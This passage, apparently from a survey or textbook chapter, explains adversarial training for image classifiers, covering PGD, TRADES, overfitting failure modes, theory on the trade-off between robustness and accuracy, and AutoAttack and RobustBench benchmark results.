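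Near-ties of this kind are probably common in real networks. Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart but reach similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues also found. Latorre and colleagues therefore compute each update from several adversarial examples. On the image collection CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster early in training. But plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are both very common, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

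Even with a perfect attack, adversarial training may not converge. Balcan and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even for a linear classifier when attacker and defender take turns making their best reply. For example, a feature might average +0.05 for one class, with ε = 0.1. The attacker pushes it down to −0.05, so the classifier learns to give it a negative weight. The attacker then pushes it up to 0.15, and the classifier switches back to a positive weight. The stable solution is to ignore the feature, but the classifier never reaches it if both sides keep making their full best reply. Real training differs from this game because it takes small steps.

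The theorem therefore explains the method but does not guarantee that it works. The main evidence that it does is experimental, beginning with Mądry and colleagues' observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories. One round of PGD adversarial training goes as follows:

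1. Take a batch of training images, often 128, with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation set.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take k PGD steps, projecting the images back into the set after each one.
4. Run the altered images through the network with their original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss.
5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

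Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. The seven steps could move a pixel by up to 14 brightness levels, nearly the 16 between its lower and upper limits. They ran the attack only once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would use a new random start anyway.

Discarding the altered images is essential because the network's weights will have changed by the time the same photograph is used again, and the old attack may no longer work. A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples would learn to resist attacks on an earlier version of itself but could still be vulnerable to new attacks.

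### The cost of the search

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. Each attack step adds another pair, so training with k attack steps needs k + 1 pairs per batch. With seven steps, training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

Total training time depends heavily on engineering. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training took about 80 hours. Wong and colleagues completed training with the same number of attack steps in 69 minutes, using lower numerical precision and a better learning-rate schedule.

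Developers of large models also use fewer attack steps to reduce computation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study from November 2026, describes four robust ImageNet classifiers trained with only three attack steps. Three of the four went through the data 300 times, with four pairs of forward and backward passes per image each time, for a total of 1,200 pairs per image. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes dropping the search for adversarial examples altogether and instead penalising the network for reacting to changes in a fixed set of directions, those it amplifies most.

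Robustness also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, even though the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training. A boundary that stays at least ε away from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

### TRADES and the price of clean accuracy

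Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on altered images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, addressed this by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

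min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the categories, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second rewards giving the same answer throughout the perturbation set, whether or not that answer is right. The weight β sets the balance between them. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

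The attack now searches for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the prediction for the clean image. D measures this difference. Both D and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the search has to start with a tiny random change to that image.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with an ε of about 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
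|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 3 to 5 loses about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. A car maker that expects attacks to be rare would therefore choose a low β, if it used the method at all.

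The main advantage of TRADES is control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. It is less clear that it beats the original method at the same task. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared the two on the same network under a strong set of attacks. TRADES raised robust accuracy from 50.8 to 51.9 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 84.9 to 82.7 percent.

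### Single-step training and its collapse

The most obvious way to save computation is to use a single attack step. This takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but it has a history of failing completely. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the fast gradient sign method, and it classified 95.1 percent of images correctly under that same attack but none under PGD.

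Wong and colleagues' simple remedy was to start the single step from a random point in the perturbation set and make it slightly longer than ε, at 10/255 for an ε of 8/255. After 12 minutes of training, the network had a robust accuracy of 46.1 percent against a strong PGD attack, compared with 0.0 percent without the random start. They describe the method as being as effective as PGD training, but in their own results, seven-step PGD training with the same engineering reached 50.7 percent.

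The remedy also worked only within narrow limits, and with a step of 16/255, robust accuracy was zero again. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded it in a network trained without the random start. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. A developer who tested the network only with the attack used in training would have mistaken the failure for a large improvement.

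Single-step adversarial training can collapse because curvature in the loss lets the step miss the worst point in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby, and found that the two stopped aligning when the network collapsed. The network had learned a loss so sharply curved that a full step in the initial gradient direction caused no error, while smaller steps still did.

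Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to shift every pixel by the full ε. Robust accuracy stayed at about 50.5 percent, so variety was not essential. They then removed the random start and shortened the single step to 7/255, which worked about as well as the random start (45.4 against 45.6 percent). The random start apparently helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, and the loss is closer to a straight line over short distances.

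A random start therefore only postpones the collapse in robust accuracy. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at nearby points point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at larger values of ε and brought single-step training close to ten-step PGD.

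### When longer training hurts

Training with many attack steps can lead to a slower problem, overfitting. An ordinary network usually keeps improving on new images, or at least gets no worse, as training goes on. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks became less robust on new images even as they kept getting better at resisting attacks on their training images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on new images peaked at 56.8 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6 percent by the end of training. On ImageNet with an ε of 4/255, it fell from 37.3 to 14.5 percent.

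This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it develops gradually and also affects networks trained with strong attacks. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on the weights and several ways of varying the training images. None of these alone did better than early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest.

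Early stopping also changed how researchers saw the field's recent progress, because it raised the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original method to 56.8 percent, against the 56.6 percent that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also relied on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4 percent. They used the test images to choose when to stop, which slightly inflates the result. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by using 1,024 separate images, and still found a small advantage for TRADES.

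Weight averaging is a complementary remedy that requires no additional attacks. The developer keeps an average of the weights from many successive updates and uses it as the final model. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging consistently improved robustness and that, without extra data, the gain was as large as that from TRADES.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to the loss that the attack maximises. They replaced that loss with a measure of how far a wrong category's score exceeds the correct one's. The overfitting disappeared on CIFAR-10, but the final networks were only about as robust as those trained with standard methods, so overfitting can't be the only limit on their robustness.

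### More images

Training on more images also narrows the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, and the extra images don't need human labels. Gowal and colleagues filled half of each batch with images from a set of 500,000, taken from a large web collection and labelled by a standard classifier. Their best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255 rose from 57.2 to 65.9 percent. With an unchanged network and the original training method, robust accuracy rose from 50.8 to 58.4 percent and clean accuracy from 84.9 to 90.9 percent. Most other improvements reduce clean accuracy somewhat or bring much smaller gains.

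TRADES suits unlabelled images particularly well, because its second term compares two predictions and never uses the label.

When real images are scarce, developers can add generated ones to the training set. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes work that does this with diffusion models, which are trained to turn random noise into realistic images. Better diffusion models have brought further gains in robustness. The attack still has to alter each generated image during training, just as it does with real ones.

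### The case for the method

The main argument for adversarial training is that it directly targets what a defender cares about, performance under the worst permitted attack. Many other defences make attacks harder to compute without removing the model's errors, and stronger attacks have since broken many of these defences. PGD adversarial training has held up much better.

Robey and colleagues object that a higher loss does not always mean a classification error. Suppose a network has ten categories. For one altered image, it assigns the correct label a probability of 0.11 and each wrong label about 0.099, so it still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 2.21. For another, it assigns the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.46, so it misclassifies the image, with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first image over the second and miss the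 error.

This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. As Zhang and colleagues note, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the robust error, so a network with a worst-case loss near zero on every image would be robust. But on anything harder than handwritten digits, networks are far from that point, so the difference between loss and error matters. Robey and colleagues' attack runs a separate search for each wrong category, which is manageable with ten categories but takes a lot of computation with a thousand.

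An adversarially trained network also needs no more computation at run time than a standard network of the same size, which is valuable in a car that has a fraction of a second to react. Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast this with smoothing, a certified defence that slows down every prediction. The advantage shrinks if the developer chooses a larger network for robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' baseline tests, a network with five times as many parameters gained about two percentage points of robust accuracy.

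Developers can also replace PGD with another attack without changing the rest of the training algorithm, as long as a computer can simulate that attack quickly enough to run it on every batch. Rice and colleagues cite versions for image transformations, other measures of distance, and several kinds of attack at once. In principle, a developer could simulate stickers on road signs the same way the attackers did.

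Adversarial training can strengthen other defences. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that relies on a classifier's margins, or how far the top category scores above the others. Adversarial training widened the margins on clean images, so the detector could catch attacks with a better balance of detections and false alarms.

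### Protection only against the training attack

An adversarially trained network learns to resist the changes in its perturbation set, but the training objective does not reward it for resisting others. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautiously describes the method as empirically giving good robustness "at least" against the kind of perturbation used in training.

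Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits shows how narrow this protection can be. They trained it with an ε of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply when the attack went slightly beyond that limit. The network was small enough for them to inspect its weights. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each set every pixel below a certain brightness to zero. If a pixel is more than ε below that threshold, no permitted change to it has any effect.

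Thresholding pixel values works on MNIST because the digits are nearly pure black and white and no pixel may change by more than ε. An attacker who changes fewer pixels by a larger amount can get past the threshold, which probably helps explain why Gilmer and colleagues could defeat a network that relied on thresholding by altering only the background or drawing a line across the digit.

Most published robust models were trained against changes of 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel. A black sticker on a white part of a road sign can change the pixels it covers by more than 200/255.

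## What theory proves about robust training

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TRADES lost clean accuracy whenever it gained robust accuracy. Experiments like these can't show whether a better method would avoid the loss. A proof can settle that question only for data that meet its assumptions, and theorists disagree about whether photographs meet them.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

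Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

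When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 52 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.997 percent of the time. A classifier that uses the average does much better than one that uses x₁.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.08, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. The mean of their average then becomes −0.04y, so the average almost always has the wrong sign. The same shift is far too small to change the sign of x₁.

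A cleverer classifier can't escape this, because the altered weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Consider the inputs on which x₁ and the weak features point to different labels. In clean data they make up a share 1 − p of all inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack they make up a share p, and x₁ is right. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two situations. If the classifier sides with x₁ on a fraction q of these inputs, it gets at least (1 − p)q of all clean inputs wrong. A clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore requires q ≤ δ/(1 − p). Under attack, siding with x₁ yields correct answers on a share pq of inputs, which leads to the bound:

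robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

A classifier could also predict the opposite label when x₁ and the weak features agree, but this can't raise the limit on robust accuracy as long as p is at least one half. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent has at most 76 percent. For this distribution, no classifier can be both nearly perfect on clean inputs and robust, however much data or computing power is used to train it.

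Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training is the right method in this setting when robustness is needed. A linear classifier trained the ordinary way has more than 99 percent clean accuracy but less than 1 percent robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features, which gives it 95 percent clean and robust accuracy. If all errors are equally bad, adversarial training is an improvement only when attackers alter more than about 5 percent of inputs.

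### Room between the classes

The proof assumes that classes overlap and that the attacker is strong enough to reverse the weak features. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether real images meet these conditions. For four standard datasets, the paper measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one in a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

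| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between categories |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every collection, the distance is more than twice the usual ε, so an altered image is still closer to its own category than to any other. A classifier that always chose the nearest category would be perfectly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods, which produce networks that do much worse on new images than on training images, and is not intrinsic. On the house numbers, adding dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent.

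The experiment with dropout is good evidence that current methods waste some accuracy. The distances are weaker evidence because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they describe a finite collection and not all the images it might have contained. Data from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also pass the distance test, even though the trade-off is provably unavoidable for that distribution. Two random inputs with 10,000 features almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. Among 50,000 such inputs, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by about 4 in some feature, while 2ε is only 0.16.

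Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, but the accurate classifier that is easy to learn relies on the sign of a single fragile feature. A robust classifier has to reproduce an arbitrary yes-or-no function of all the other features, and a learner can infer almost nothing about such a function from a few examples.

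*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) narrows the dispute. It proves that, among all possible two-class classifiers, however complex, the most robust one has a decision boundary close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between the boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. One condition is that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other as one moves away from the accurate boundary.

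Morris and colleagues describe the 2018 trade-off as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the unavoidable loss shrinks with ε. If the attacker in the example can shift features by only 0.01 instead of 0.08, the average still gives the right answer 99.87 percent of the time. The dispute is therefore largely about the attacker's strength relative to the signal in the weak features.

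Morris and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1, C = 2 and ten features (d = 10), that is 10²⁰ examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, one simplified kind of network loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy when trained adversarially, however much data it gets. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), states the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy only for some distributions, and nobody has proved whether photographs of roads follow one of them.

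### Changing the definition

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the trade-off comes from the training objective. Suppose an image x shows a stop sign with probability 0.9, and a slightly different image x′ does so with probability 0.6. The usual min–max objective rewards an output of 0.9 at both images when it starts from x, and 0.6 at both when it starts from x′. The objective therefore penalises even a model that outputs the true probabilities, and pushes the model towards outputs that vary too little.

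Their alternative, SCORE, compares the model's output at x′ with the true probability at x′, so the most accurate model is also the most robust by definition. Developers can't minimise SCORE directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs. But Pang and colleagues proved that if the objective measures error with a proper distance, SCORE and the usual robust error R are related by

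|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the perturbation set. Lowering R helps until it reaches C. Pushing it further forces SCORE up again, which may partly explain robust overfitting. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at roughly that point.

The idea led to a better loss function, but it reconciles the two goals less than the title suggests. In the example with the weak features, the attack produces inputs that are typical of the wrong class, so the true probabilities at those inputs favour the wrong label. A model that outputs these true probabilities has a perfect SCORE and a robust accuracy close to zero. Faint changes to a clear photograph of a stop sign, however, hardly affect the true probabilities, so C is close to zero and the two definitions nearly coincide.

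### More examples

Robustness can also require more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes centred on opposite points, with bell-shaped noise around each. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of +1 or −1, and every mean has the opposite sign in the other class. A learner that has seen a single example can use it as the weights w of a linear classifier. On a new input, the score for the correct class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

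An attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Here the weights are mostly noise, and the sum is about 40,700. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 20,300, and the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise, which reduces the sum to about 15,000. The attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, and the classifier withstands it more than 99 percent of the time.

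More generally, when one example is enough for clean accuracy, robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can beat this rate by more than a factor of about log d. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, but the proof leaves constants unspecified, so this is not an estimate of how many examples real images require. The theorem is about the number of labelled examples, so it is compatible with Gowal and colleagues' finding that unlabelled web images greatly improve robustness. That finding also suggests that a shortage of data is part of the problem.

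The need for extra training data also depends on the kind of data. If every feature takes one of only two values, thresholding removes that need. Mądry and colleagues found that their network for handwritten digits had learned to do this, which is a reason not to expect success on MNIST to carry over to colour photographs.

When data is scarce, adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they trained on a small part of MNIST. As they added images, the gain disappeared, and adversarial training then lowered clean accuracy.

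### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be larger, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. A low L means small changes to an image have small effects on the output.

Suppose a network with p parameters has to fit n images, each consisting of d numbers, with random labels of +1 or −1. On the kind of high-dimensional data that Bubeck and Sellke assume, a function with a low L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that any one such function fits all the labels is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, if one ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of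 them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², or equivalently:

L ≥ about √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to memorise the labels, but L is then at least about √d. Keeping L low takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. The full theorem assumes moderately sized parameters and some label noise, and it applies only to networks that fit part of that noise. Developers can avoid this parameter requirement by stopping training early, which Rice and colleagues recommend anyway.

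In an estimate they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke also suggest that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had at most about a billion. The estimate assumes that the images have an effective dimension of a few thousand, but they also cite a study that puts it at about 40, which would lower the requirement to roughly 560 million parameters. Robust networks had already reached that size. Because the estimate depends so much on the assumed dimension, the law is of little use for deciding how large a car's network should be.

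Recent theorems reach the same conclusion under weaker assumptions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the law up to a logarithmic factor for a common type of two-layer network without limiting the weights. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that the law can fail for three-layer networks with unlimited weights. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to data that vary more widely than the original proof allowed. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that others have extended it to common classification losses. But all these results are lower limits, so a network that is large enough can still be fragile.

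### Features that predict well and break easily

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example predict well together but fail after a small shift. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain such features too. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns useful features whether or not they are robust.

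To test this, they took each training image, picked a target category and used a standard network to compute a small change that made the network classify the image as that category. They saved the altered image under the target label, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labeled a cat. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

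| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed wrong label per category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 percent. The 43.7 percent result is the most informative because every dog in that version got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible dogs would have misclassified real ones. The network must have relied on the faint changes instead, so those changes contain real information about the categories.

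On this account, adversarial training works by stopping the network from using fragile features, which directly causes some loss of clean accuracy. Improving ordinary training would not remove the vulnerability. The account also explains transfer, since separately trained networks tend to learn the same fragile features. It does not imply that robustness always reduces accuracy, and Ilyas and colleagues give an example of data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but only robust training finds it.

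*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that in the version with random labels, faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version with fixed wrong labels rules out this explanation, because there the robust features point to the wrong category.

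In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised a deeper objection by constructing attacks that fool one network while ten others answer correctly. The attacks succeeded against their target 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for PGD attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, the new network scored 2.5 percent on real photographs, compared with 23.7 percent when the experiment used PGD. These adversarial examples contain almost nothing a network can learn from, so they look like errors specific to one model.

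Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. A robust classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After one pass through the data, the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels and was robust. By the end of training it had memorised them, and a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every image.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, but maintained that fixing those bugs would leave the remaining examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further than Nakkiran and disputes that the fragile patterns are real features. For someone defending a commercial car, attacks that transfer between models are the more pressing problem, and the shared-features account explains those best.

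### From theorems to streets

These theorems assume a given perturbation set, usually defined by a limit on the change to each feature or on the total change. Their conclusions can depend entirely on that choice. In the example with 10,000 weak features, robustness lowers clean accuracy by almost nothing at ε = 0.01 and by about five points at ε = 0.08, on the same data.

Tsipras and colleagues say the right set of perturbations to defend against depends on the application. Theorists on both sides of the dispute, including Engstrom and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, accept that the usual limits on perturbations exclude most of the changes that matter. Yang and colleagues also warn that curated benchmark datasets may create a false sense of security.

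To apply a trade-off theorem to stop signs, someone would have to describe how street photographs vary and list every sticker, print and projection an attacker might use. For a security checkpoint, the list would have to include the metal shapes a passenger might pack next to a weapon. No theorem provides these descriptions. A light pulsed at a camera lens is outside the sets of attacks the proofs cover, so they don't show whether robustness to it is possible or what trade-off it would involve.

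## Benchmark results on robustness gained and accuracy lost

Testing a defence experimentally requires choosing a perturbation set, a collection of images and an attack. For years each group that proposed a defence made these choices for itself. A badly tuned attack makes a weak model look robust, so readers could not tell whether a new record came from a better defence or a worse attack. Since 2020 a standard attack and a public table of results have largely solved this problem for image classifiers.

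### A fixed attack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many false claims of robustness to PGD itself. PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and the best size varies from model to model. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole perturbation set. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, then resumes from the best image found so far.

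PGD can also fail because of the loss it maximises. Suppose a network gives three categories the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. The correct category has a probability of 0.87, and the usual loss has a clear slope. Now multiply every score by 100. The network makes the same decisions, but the probability of the other two categories falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer rounds to zero at the usual precision. PGD then has no slope to follow, so the network looks robust. Croce and Hein's alternative loss uses the ratio of the correct category's lead over the second category to its lead over the third. This ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

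Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8 percent against the most reliable version of ordinary PGD with the usual loss, and 48.5 percent against Auto-PGD with the new loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each loss and then two older attacks. One looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the other uses only the model's outputs, in case the gradients are misleading. Each attack runs only on images where the previous ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, since an attack designed for a particular defence might still do better.

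### Seven years on one leaderboard

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) publicly rank models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They run the attack themselves, so developers don't evaluate their own models. They exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because such defences often block standard attacks without removing the errors. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the table shows the lower accuracy next to the AutoAttack result.

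Even established methods lost a few points. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6 percent for TRADES, and AutoAttack found 53.1. Rice and colleagues' entry fell from a reported 58 percent to 53.4. The main steps in the CIFAR-10 ranking at an ε of 8/255, according to RobustBench, are:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
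| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Training with unlabelled web images, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Training with 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Training with 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

As developers used more data and larger networks, the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 56 to 26 percent, and clean accuracy also rose. But the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the dataset's tiny images, which span only ten categories, when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 3 percent of the brightness range.

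Some recent papers give the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 75.28 percent, with 93.6 percent clean accuracy. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already trained robust network, achieved this result against AutoAttack. A stronger attack, which computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the operation that MeanSparse adds, has since lowered the robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 results and has a separate table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

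| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain became a small loss. A fixed attack makes results comparable, but it also gives developers a target that a method can beat without making the model more robust. The same happened to a 2021 entry based on differential equations, which fell from 71.3 to 64.2 percent under a further attack.

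The rankings have changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have trained better models without submitting them, but the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list that has held up against further attacks is still 73.71 percent.

On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 categories, the usual ε is only 4/255. The package page of Croce and colleagues lists a ResNet-50 from 2020 with 64.0 percent clean and 35.0 percent robust accuracy, while a standard ResNet-50 has 76.5 percent clean and 0 percent robust accuracy. The current leader, a much larger network, has 78.6 percent clean and 59.7 percent robust accuracy, so it beats the older standard network even on clean images. The attacker may change each pixel only half as much as on CIFAR-10, so the two records can't be used to judge which task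 is harder.

### The accuracy a developer gives up

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how well a standard model would have done. To add that comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings, Bunzel looked up the clean accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture and the best clean accuracy of any standard model. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

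| Ranking | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

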